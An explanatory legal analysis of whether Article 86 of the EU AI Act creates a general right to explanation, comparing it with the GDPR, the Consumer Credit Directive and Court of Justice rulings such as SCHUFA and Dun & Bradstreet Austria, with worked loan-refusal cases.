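# Does the EU AI Act create a general right to an explanation?

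## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 86, titled "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", entitles some people to an explanation when an organisation has used certain AI systems in reaching a decision about them. Popular summaries tend to leave out the limits on which people and which systems are covered. In one common version, everyone may demand an explanation of any decision that involves AI. In another, AI systems must be explainable to the public.

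The shortest version of the claim comes from the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*, published when negotiators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023. A bullet point at the top lists a "Right of consumers to launch complaints and receive meaningful explanations", without limiting the right to particular kinds of system or decision. "Consumers" is also the wrong word, since Article 86 protects any "affected person", including job applicants and asylum seekers who are not consumers. The body of the press release limits the right to "decisions based on high-risk AI systems that impact their rights". But three months later, a news item from a federation of dementia associations, Alzheimer Europe's *European Parliament passes AI Act* (2024), repeated the bullet point almost word for word, again with no conditions.

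Longer treatments can leave the same impression. Douglas's (2025) Tech Policy Press commentary, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act*, correctly quotes the half of Article 86 that describes the explanation but omits the half that contains the conditions. The same passage does give the conditions for the EU's data protection law, so a reader could easily conclude that the AI Act has none. Davies Meyer, a vendor, goes further in its glossary, *Right to Explanation*, stating that the two laws "give affected individuals the right to explanation of automated decisions". Its example is a customer whom an algorithm refuses a subscription with personalised discounts. Such discounts are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so this customer would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, and any claim would have to rest on data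 protection law.

The summary on the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk is worded more loosely than the law. It includes the limit to listed high-risk systems and a warning that it has no legal force, but it refers to decisions "made by" AI systems. The official text below it covers a decision that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a system. For example, a bank clerk who reads a credit score and then refuses the loan has taken such a decision.

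The version of the claim about explainable systems is popular among engineers. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) point out in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* that researchers in explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making model outputs intelligible, have repeatedly cited a "right to explanation" to justify their design choices. Article 86 contains no design standard. It requires the organisation that made a decision to explain that decision to the person affected, and gives the general public no right to an explanation.

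### The terms behind the right

The AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and permits high-risk systems subject to requirements. This structure goes back to the Commission's first draft, as *Artificial intelligence act*, an EU Legislation in Progress briefing from that time, shows. Some other systems, such as chatbots, carry lighter disclosure duties, and general-purpose models have their own chapter. Most remaining uses of AI face few or no obligations under the Act.

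An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is under Annex I, which lists EU product laws on matters such as machinery and medical devices. According to the law firm Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations*, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the laws require an outside body to assess it. The second is under Annex III, which lists eight areas of use. One is critical infrastructure, and the research programme AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) lists the other seven: biometrics, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

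The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for purposes that are not purely private. If a software company builds a tool for ranking job applications and a supermarket chain uses it to hire, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A rejected applicant who has a right under Article 86 can exercise it against the chain.

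The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU law that governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people and gives those people rights over it. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement, if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone.

### What Article 86 provides

Paragraph 1 gives an affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure systems. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

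Paragraph 2 removes the right where EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, makes exceptions or restrictions. Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. The July 2026 amendments did not change the wording of any of the three paragraphs.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The phrase "right to explanation" was in use years before the AI Act was drafted. In June 2016, two months after the GDPR's adoption, Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told machine-learning researchers that the new law would "effectively create" one. Their legal argument, about a paragraph long, combines two sets of provisions. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR entitle people to information about the use of their data, including, for solely automated decisions,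 "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where Article 22 permits such decisions by contract or consent, it requires safeguards that include "at least" human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the outcome. Goodman and Flaxman took these provisions together to mean that someone would have to explain the algorithm's decision. They reasoned that an explanation would, at a minimum, show how the inputs relate to the prediction, so that a loan applicant could learn which features counted most and whether belonging to a minority made approval less likely.

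The idea spread quickly, and by 2017 researchers, the UK's data protection regulator, a House of Commons committee and *Wired* had all repeated it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi cited them in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* and argued that they were all mistaken. Their argument depends on a distinction between explaining how a system works in general and explaining how it reached a particular decision. A lender can tell applicants what types of data its score uses and what the score is for before scoring anyone. It can tell an applicant which of her data mattered, and how much weight they had, only after scoring her. The popular claim was about this second kind of explanation, and Wachter and colleagues found no binding right to it anywhere in the GDPR.

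Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists safeguards for automated decisions, but an explanation is not among them. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" appears only in recital 71, alongside nearly the same list of safeguards. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and set out its reasons. They have no binding force of their own. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that a recital may help to interpret a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". The omission from Article 22(3) also seems deliberate. During the negotiations, Parliament wanted the explanation in the binding article, the Council (the member states' governments) suggested the recital, and the final text followed the Council.

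Wachter and colleagues accused Goodman and Flaxman of mixing recital 71 with the binding articles. That accusation looks unfair, because the 2016 paper cites the recital only on discrimination and notes that recitals are not law. The criticism better fits later retellings, such as the Davies Meyer glossary, which traces the right to Article 22 and recital 71.

The two sides are more evenly matched on Articles 13 to 15. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to inform people around the time it collects their data, before it has made any decision about them, so they can only cover the system in general. Article 15 is harder to dismiss, because a person may invoke it at any time, including after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues replied that Article 15 repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, and that most member states had interpreted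 the equivalent right in the 1995 Data Protection Directive as covering only general functionality. They called the remaining right a "right to be informed". They also admitted that the wording of Article 15 was not enough to settle the question, and that courts might one day interpret the "suitable measures" in Article 22 as including an explanation.

Other scholars were closer to Goodman and Flaxman. Margot Kaminski, whom Gyevnar and colleagues cite, argued that a right to contest a decision calls for information specific to the individual. In April 2024 AlgoSoc judged that opinion had shifted towards finding a right to an explanation in the GDPR, and the Court of Justice has since ruled on the question. Whichever reading is correct, the GDPR does not create a general right. As Wachter and colleagues pointed out, even if recital 71 were binding, it would cover only solely automated decisions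 with legal or similarly significant effects.

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, shared the doubts about the text, which they called a "strange mishmash", but they worried more about whether the right would be of any use. They argued that few important decisions are wholly automated, though the human's part may be nominal. Ordinary people rarely use the access rights they already have, and journalists and insiders benefit most from them. An explanation of one refusal may not reveal a biased system, because bias often shows up only across many users. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right gives the illusion of a remedy but changes little.

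They saw more promise in a French law of 2016 on decisions by public administrations. On request, an administration must disclose, among other things, how far and in what way an algorithm contributed to the decision, so the right also covers decisions in which software only assisted an official. Article 86 also covers such decisions, since the explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the decision need not be solely automated.

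### From "request" to "obtain"

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206*, 2021). The proposal gave no individual rights to people affected by AI systems. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrong or biased decisions. It expected the records that AI systems had to keep to help people seek redress for the rest, presumably under existing law.

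On 14 June 2023, Parliament voted to add a right to explanation to the Commission's proposal. It adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) summary of the vote. The full list on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes a new chapter on remedies, with a right to complain to a national authority and, in Article 68c, "A right to explanation of individual decision-making". The list shows no corresponding Commission text for that article. Ursula Pachl of the European Consumer Organisation welcomed "the creation of rights for consumers" in a statement that appeared in Fortune's *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (2023).

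Parliament's article gave people a right to "request" an explanation, and that word remained after the December 2023 deal. The Cardiff University blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024) found it still in the February 2024 draft and objected that anyone can already request anything. On this view, the draft gave people less than the right to "receive" explanations that Parliament's press release had announced. The wording was certainly weak, but the objection probably overstates the gap. Paragraph 2 of Parliament's amendment refers to "the obligation under paragraph 1", which makes little sense unless the deployer had a duty to respond.

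Parliament approved the agreed Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) summary records. In the final text "obtain" has replaced "request", which removes the doubt. On most other points the right had become narrower since June 2023:

| | Parliament's Article 68c (June 2023) | Final Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | to "request" an explanation | to "obtain" explanations |
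| Systems | all high-risk systems | Annex III systems, except critical infrastructure |
| Harm, as the person sees it | health, safety, fundamental rights, socio-economic well-being, or other rights deriving from the Act's obligations | health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Content | role of the system, main parameters of the decision, related input data | role of the system, main elements of the decision |
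| Other EU law | applies alongside the GDPR's Articles 13, 14, 15 and 22 | applies only where EU law does not already provide the right |

The loss of "related input data" may matter most to someone who suspects a simple mistake, such as a wrong income figure, because Parliament's version would have explicitly covered that data. The change in the last row turned a right that people could use alongside the GDPR into one that applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Even Parliament's version, the wider of the two, covered only high-risk systems, so neither version matches the unconditional right in the December 2023 bullet point.

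## Which decisions does Article 86 cover?

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of a decision only if the decision meets eight conditions. The hardest to meet is probably that Annex III must list the AI system's purpose.

### The system

The software must first be an AI system. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Some software that makes decisions automatically does not fit this definition, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) acknowledge. For example, a program that multiplies call minutes by a fixed price probably infers nothing.

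These guidelines set out how the European Commission understands the high-risk category. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish them until 19 May, and they are still a draft. The consultation ran until 23 July, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. The final version will not be binding either, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

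Annex III must also list the system's intended use. The Annex names particular uses within each of eight areas, and the list is exhaustive, so a system does not qualify just by belonging to one of the areas. The table gives one example per area and the limits most likely to matter. The examples come from the official text, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces.

| Annex III area | Example of a listed use | Limits |
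|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | identifying people at a distance by their faces | not checks that only confirm a person is who they claim to be |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | safety components in the electricity supply | Article 86 excludes this whole area |
| 3. Education | deciding who gets a university place | monitoring for cheating counts only during tests |
| 4. Employment | filtering job applications | allocating tasks counts only if based on behaviour or personal traits |
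| 5. Essential services and benefits | scoring a person's creditworthiness | not detecting financial fraud; among insurance, only life and health |
| 6. Law enforcement | evaluating the reliability of evidence | only systems for law enforcement authorities, or for bodies that support them or act for them |
| 7. Migration and borders | helping to examine asylum applications | not verifying travel documents |
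| 8. Justice and democratic processes | helping a judge to research and apply the law | not tools that only organise a political campaign |

The limits in the fifth area affect everyday transactions. The list includes systems that score loan applicants but not those that only detect fraudulent payments, so a customer has no claim under Article 86 when such a system blocks a transfer. It also omits systems that price car or home insurance. For life and health insurance, the Annex mentions only risk assessment and pricing. The law firm William Fry concludes from the draft guidelines that a system used solely to manage claims is not covered, which would exclude many disputes between patients and their insurers. The firm adds that the fraud exception applies only to credit scoring, so a health insurance pricing system remains high-risk even if it can also help to detect fraud.

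A system's intended use is the one its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This could tempt providers to describe their products vaguely, but under the draft guidelines a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. An employer that turns a chatbot not classed as high-risk into a tool for ranking candidates may take on the provider's duties under Article 25. Since the employer is also the deployer, a rejected candidate would still know to ask the employer for an explanation.

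### The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk

Even a listed system can escape the high-risk class. Under Article 6(3), it is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider can rely on this exemption if the system's intended task meets at least one of four conditions. The draft guidelines illustrate each of them:

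- **A narrow procedural task.** The system sorts school applications by the level applied for, without judging the applicants.
- **Improving finished human work.** The system flags contradictions in a completed report but does not change its conclusion.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** The system looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading, and a person properly reviews anything it finds.
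- **A preparatory task.** The system gives a benefits official references to the relevant legal provisions before the official assesses the case.

The European Commission wants authorities to interpret these conditions narrowly. Scoring or ranking applications is more than a narrow procedural task, and so is labelling documents "useful" or "less useful". A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare the assessment. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts, because the Commission looks at their combined influence on the decision.

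According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 6* page, a listed system that profiles people is "always" high-risk, whichever of the four conditions it meets. Its provider therefore cannot claim the exemption by arguing that the profiling is merely preparatory or has little influence. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their work performance, finances, health or reliability. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses a system to find deviations from its past recruitment decisions, which might qualify for the exemption. But the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it remains high-risk. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, since it need not involve any prediction or judgement about them. Credit scores and candidate rankings do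 involve such a judgement, so the exemption should rarely affect the people most likely to want an explanation.

Borderline cases could still cause trouble because providers assess for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. They must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database, and market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that check compliance) can reverse the assessment and impose penalties. Until an authority does so, a deployer can answer a request for an explanation by saying that the system is not high-risk. Krystyna Nizioł (2025), in *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure*, expects disputes over what counts as a "significant" risk.

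### The deployer's decision

The deployer must have taken the decision. This condition is easy to apply when a bank runs its own scoring system and refuses a loan, but harder when one company produces a score and another acts on it. Suppose a credit reference agency scores a customer with an AI system and sells the score to a phone company, which refuses her a contract. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system, but the phone company took the decision and may never have used the system.

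Read literally, Article 86 might then give the customer no claim against either company. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller et al., 2025), a study for Austria's social affairs ministry, suggests that the score can itself be a decision, which would let her ask the agency for an explanation. Nizioł reaches a similar result for scores that clearly influenced the final decision, drawing on the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on credit scores under the GDPR. Letting her ask the agency seems sensible, because the phone company may not know how the score was calculated. But the Court was interpreting a different law, and it has not yet said whether the same reasoning applies to Article 86.

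### "On the basis of" or "mainly"?

Article 86 covers decisions made "on the basis of the output" of an AI system, while recital 171 uses the phrase "based mainly upon the output" (Holistic AI, *Recital 171*). The two phrases may lead to different results when a person and a system both contribute to a decision.

If an employer's AI system rejects a job candidate automatically, or a recruiter approves its recommendation after a glance, the decision meets both tests. The decision would meet neither test if the recruiter saw a low score but rejected the candidate only because she lacked a licence that the job requires. The case is harder when the recruiter weighs the score against an interview and references, and the score is one substantial reason among several. That decision is made on the basis of the output in the ordinary sense, but it may not be mainly based on it.

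According to Hospes and colleagues, the legal commentators Feiler and Forgó take the narrower view, under which Article 86 does not cover a decision that the system only partly prepared. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC, 2026) and the law firm Steptoe, in its *EU AI Act Decoded*, also describe the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output. Both seem to be summarising the recital rather than arguing for the narrower view. BEUC's wording is a little surprising, since consumers would gain from the wider reading.

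Hospes and colleagues take the wider view, which they also attribute to the commentators Hornung, Anderl and Ciarnau, that the output need only have significantly influenced the decision. Their main argument is that the article is binding and the recital is not. They cite a Court of Justice judgment that a recital cannot justify an interpretation clearly contrary to the wording of a provision. That does not settle the matter, because the recital's "mainly" arguably makes the article's "on the basis of" more precise without contradicting it. Hospes and colleagues also rely on the recital when they argue that only negative legal effects count.

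The Act's structure offers better arguments for the wider reading. Article 6(3) already takes systems that do not materially influence decisions out of the high-risk class, so a second, stricter test in Article 86 is less necessary to exclude trivial uses. The deployer must also explain the system's role in the procedure, and that information is most useful when the role was only partial. The wider reading therefore looks stronger, but a deployer can reasonably defend the narrower one until the Court of Justice decides.

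However, the draft guidelines state explicitly that a provider cannot make a listed system low-risk just by requiring a person to approve its output. The recruiter's contribution may determine whether Article 86 covers a particular rejection, but the CV tool is high-risk either way.

### The person and the effect

Scholars disagree about whether a company can be an "affected person". Nizioł thinks it can, because the text does not limit "person" to human beings. Hospes and colleagues note that other provisions refer expressly to "natural persons", the legal term for human beings, and that the legislature added this limit to Article 27 but not to Article 86. They also give the example of a small company that loses a vital loan because of an AI credit score and cannot use the GDPR, which does not protect companies. Against including companies, the commentator Hartmann points out that Article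 85, on complaints, expressly names legal persons and Article 86 does not. Hospes and colleagues advise deployers to assume that companies are included.

The dispute matters less because most entries in Annex III concern the assessment of natural persons. According to the Commission's draft, a system intended only to score companies is not high-risk, but one intended to score both companies and individuals is. A company scored by such a mixed system might then have a claim to an explanation. The draft is less clear about sole traders. It treats them as natural persons even in their business activities, but in one of its examples, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data does not evaluate a natural person.

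A decision has a legal effect if it creates, changes or ends someone's legal position, for example by terminating a contract or withdrawing a benefit. The alternative, a similarly significant effect, is vaguer, and Nizioł warns it will cause the same difficulties as in the GDPR. Hospes and colleagues think only negative legal effects count, although they advise deployers to include positive ones when in doubt.

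The words "they consider" in the condition about health, safety or fundamental rights make the person's own view relevant, so an applicant who suspects discrimination shouldn't have to prove it before receiving an explanation. It is less certain whether a purely financial loss is enough. Hartmann doubts it, while others argue that some financial losses affect fundamental rights. Hospes and colleagues think the answer will probably depend on the type and size of the loss.

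Nizioł concludes that these two conditions are so broad that Article 86 could apply to almost every decision made with a high-risk system. That may be a slight overstatement, because the decision must still have a legal or similarly significant effect, whatever the affected person thinks. But people refused jobs, loans or asylum should easily meet both conditions.

The last condition is that no exception under paragraph 2 applies. Hospes and colleagues expect such exceptions to concern particular subjects or sectors. A member state might, for example, try to exempt a police tool whose explanation would expose an investigation. The extent of the right could therefore differ between countries, even though the list of high-risk systems is the same throughout the EU. Paragraph 3 can narrow the right further where EU law already provides it elsewhere.

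### Four cases

A job applicant has a good claim if a CV tool ranks her low and a recruiter then rejects her. Annex III lists tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates, and a tool that evaluates candidates from their personal data is profiling them, so the exemption does not apply. The employer is the deployer, a lost job opportunity is probably a significant effect, and the applicant may well consider that the rejection harmed her right to equal treatment. The rest depends on how far the recruiter relied on the ranking. If he read only the twenty highest-ranked applications and hers was not among them, the decision meets both the "on the basis of" test and the "mainly" test. If he read every application carefully and treated the ranking as one factor, her claim may depend on which test the Court of Justice adopts.

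A patient whose doctor uses an AI medical device to assess a scan may have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even if the stakes are high. Such a device can be high-risk under Annex I, which Article 86 does not cover. Article 86 would cover a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, or one that a public authority uses to decide who is eligible for healthcare, because Annex III lists both.

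A household that loses its electricity because an AI safety system disconnected part of the grid also has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The system falls under point 2 of Annex III, the area the article excludes. This is true however serious the effects are, even if someone in the house depends on electrical medical equipment. But if an electricity supplier refused the household a contract because of an AI credit score, point 5 would apply and the household might have a claim.

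Article 86 does not appear to cover an automatically calculated phone bill. Billing is not on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, and the billing software may not even be an AI system. Consumer law may still entitle the customer to challenge the bill if it is wrong.

### The Bulgarian references

This last case is close to the first one that a national court referred to the Court of Justice under Article 86. In November 2024, the Sofia District Court sent 17 questions about a dispute between the phone company Yettel Bulgaria and a customer. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists them in full. The company was suing over unpaid bills, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington. The customer argued that Article 86 covered the automatic calculation of the fees. The court asked whether consumers may learn which algorithm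 and parameters produced an invoice, and whether a judge may demand the source code. It did not ask whether the billing software is a high-risk AI system, although the customer has no right under Article 86 unless it is.

The same court made another reference in July 2025, in a case between the same parties. The Court of Justice held it manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records. The Bulgarian court had not given enough information about why it needed an answer, or how the EU rules related to the national law in the case. The Court of Justice therefore did not rule on the scope of Article 86, including whether it covers phone bills.

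The third reference, C-245/25, comes from a dispute between two insurance companies. An expert prepared a report for the court with the help of software that, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. The Sofia court asks whether such software comes under point 8 of Annex III, which covers systems that assist a judicial authority. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* comments that a literal reading suggests it does not, because the expert is not a judicial authority, but adds that errors and bias in the software could influence the judgment just as much as if the judge had used it. Since both parties are companies, the case also raises the unsettled question of whether a company can be an affected person, although the Sofia court did not ask it.

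EU Law Radar lists C-245/25 as pending. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) treated both that case and C-806/24 as undecided in late May 2026. He thought neither could yet succeed under Article 86, partly because the provision did not yet apply.

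## What does Article 86 add to other EU law?

Under paragraph 3, Article 86 applies "only to the extent that" other EU law does not provide the same right, so what it adds depends on what those laws already offer.

The words "to the extent that" call for a comparison between what Article 86 requires to be explained and what the other EU law does. If the legislature had written "unless", any other EU right to an explanation might have displaced Article 86 completely. As it stands, if another EU law requires an explanation of only the main elements of the decision, or only the AI system's role, Article 86 should still supply the missing part. For example, EU asylum law requires authorities to state their reasons, in fact and in law, when they reject an application. Those reasons may well cover the main elements of the decision, but they need not mention that an AI system assessed the reliability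 of the applicant's evidence. The applicant could still ask about the system's role under Article 86.

Only a right to an explanation under EU law can displace Article 86. Nizioł points to a provision of Polish banking law that already entitles people to an explanation of a creditworthiness assessment. A purely national right of this kind does not displace Article 86, and neither does the French law of 2016 on algorithms in public administration. A national law that implements an EU directive can displace it, because the right then comes from EU law.

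### Where the GDPR puts the right

Article 22 of the GDPR permits the solely automated decisions it covers only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Its safeguards, such as human intervention, do not include an explanation, so it is misleading to call the GDPR's right to an explanation "Article 22", as lawyers often do.

Under the GDPR, the right to an explanation comes from Article 15(1)(h), the part of the right of access that covers "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions defined by Article 22. The request goes to the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process the data. Article 86 of the AI Act has no counterpart to the other safeguards in Article 22, so someone who receives an explanation under Article 86 must look to other laws for a right to human review.

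### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR in December 2023, more than five years after the regulation took effect, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

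OQ went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden after the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. The court asked whether calculating a score is itself a solely automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

In *Case C-634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. It found the concept of a "decision" broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. SCHUFA produced OQ's score automatically, and the score affected her significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to tell OQ about the logic behind her score, and the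 bank generally would not have that information.

The judgment extends Article 22 to some decisions that a person formally makes, so Article 86 adds less. But the score must play "a determining role", and the judgment doesn't specify how often a bank has to follow its scores for them to meet that test. Whether the effect is significant can also be disputed. In a later Austrian case, C-568/25, a consumer association is suing the online shop Universal Versand for automatically withholding options such as "buy now, pay later" from customers with poor credit ratings. According to MLex's *EU judges to weigh if online payment refusals on credit scores breach GDPR* (2025), the Court has to clarify whether this is automated decision-making under the GDPR. Its answer could also guide courts on Article 86, which uses the same threshold.

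### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret, but it lost in court in 2019.

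CK still learned very little. The agency told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested very good credit, which did little to explain the refusal. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency would have to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

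In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, and it used recital 71 to support its reading of Article 15. Wachter and colleagues were therefore right that Article 22(3) contains no right to an explanation, but the Court found one in Article 15, which they had thought could not settle the matter.

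Even if its system is complex, the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data concisely and intelligibly. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and, according to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. If the assessment sent to the phone company differed from the one sent to CK, the agency must explain the difference too.

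The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. It did not require the agency to disclose the full algorithm. An agency cannot meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and it can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. If she saves the money over two years, she will be 34, and the model may treat her differently at that age. With some models, even a balance above $14,000 could lead to another refusal. The paper therefore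 proposes that lenders state which changes in the applicant's circumstances would invalidate the advice.

The Court also held that trade secrecy does not automatically justify withholding an explanation. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR because it fixed the outcome in advance.

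### One refused loan, decided twice

Suppose Maria asks her bank for an unsecured loan of €8,000 to buy a car. The bank runs its own AI scoring system, which gives her 430 points, and the usual minimum is 500. Assume that all the laws discussed here already apply.

In the first version, the bank's website refuses the loan within seconds and no employee looks at the application. This is a solely automated decision with a significant effect, so Maria can ask for an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The bank must tell her which data it used, how they led to the refusal and perhaps what income would have changed the result. If the bank relies on a contract or consent to justify the automation, she can also have an employee reconsider the case. Article 86 covers the refusal too, but it adds practically nothing because the GDPR explanation already deals with the main elements of the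 decision, and the system's only role was to make that decision.

In the second version, a loan officer sees the 430 points, reads Maria's payslips and phones her. The officer often approves applicants who score below 500. She refuses Maria partly because of the score and partly because Maria's job ends in three months. The officer took a real part in the decision, and the score did not determine it. The GDPR still entitles Maria to a copy of her data, including the score, so she could discover that the bank had recorded the wrong income. But it probably doesn't entitle her to an explanation. Maria could point out that Article 15(1)(h) requires information "at least in those cases" covered by Article 22, so it might require it in other cases too. However, both judgments concerned only decisions within Article 22.

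Article 86 would fill the gap by requiring the bank to explain that the two main reasons for its decision were the score and the temporary job, and what role the score played alongside the officer's own assessment.

This assumes that the refusal was "on the basis of" the score. If Article 86 covered only decisions based "mainly" on an AI system's output, Maria might get no explanation under either law, because the officer's role would be too large for either to apply. Article 86 would then cover few decisions about individuals that the GDPR does not already cover, which is another reason to prefer the wider reading.

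If the officers at Maria's bank almost never approved anyone below 500, the second version would look much more like SCHUFA. The GDPR might then apply despite the phone call.

### Consumer credit and platform work

The new Consumer Credit Directive (2023) is also relevant to Maria's second case. Article 18, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer*, gives consumers a right to an explanation whenever the assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The processing does not have to be the sole basis for the decision, so the right should cover a decision by a loan officer who consults a score. The lender must give a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The consumer may also state a view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the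 refusal. Lenders must inform consumers of these rights.

The directive would therefore displace Article 86 for most of what Maria wants to know, even though an officer made the decision. It would also give her a right to a review, which Article 86 does not include. Article 86 might still matter if the officer had refused her for a reason unrelated to creditworthiness, because the directive requires an explanation only of the creditworthiness assessment.

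The Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), does not apply to loans secured by a mortgage. The older Mortgage Credit Directive requires lenders to tell rejected applicants, where applicable, that the decision was based on automated processing, but it gives them no comparable right to an explanation. What is left for Article 86 therefore depends on the type of loan as well as the officer's part in the decision:

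| Refused loan | GDPR explanation | Consumer Credit Directive explanation | Left for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured consumer loan, fully automated | yes | yes | practically nothing |
| Unsecured consumer loan, officer weighs the score | probably not | yes | mainly reasons unrelated to creditworthiness |
| Mortgage, fully automated | yes | no | practically nothing |
| Mortgage, officer weighs the score | probably not | no | nearly the whole right |

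Arroyo Amayuelas (2025) argues in *Automated processing of data in the granting of credits* that the GDPR and the AI Act need to complement the directive's rule. Article 86(3) limits how far Article 86 can complement that rule for ordinary consumer loans, but it does not limit the AI Act's duties on testing and human oversight.

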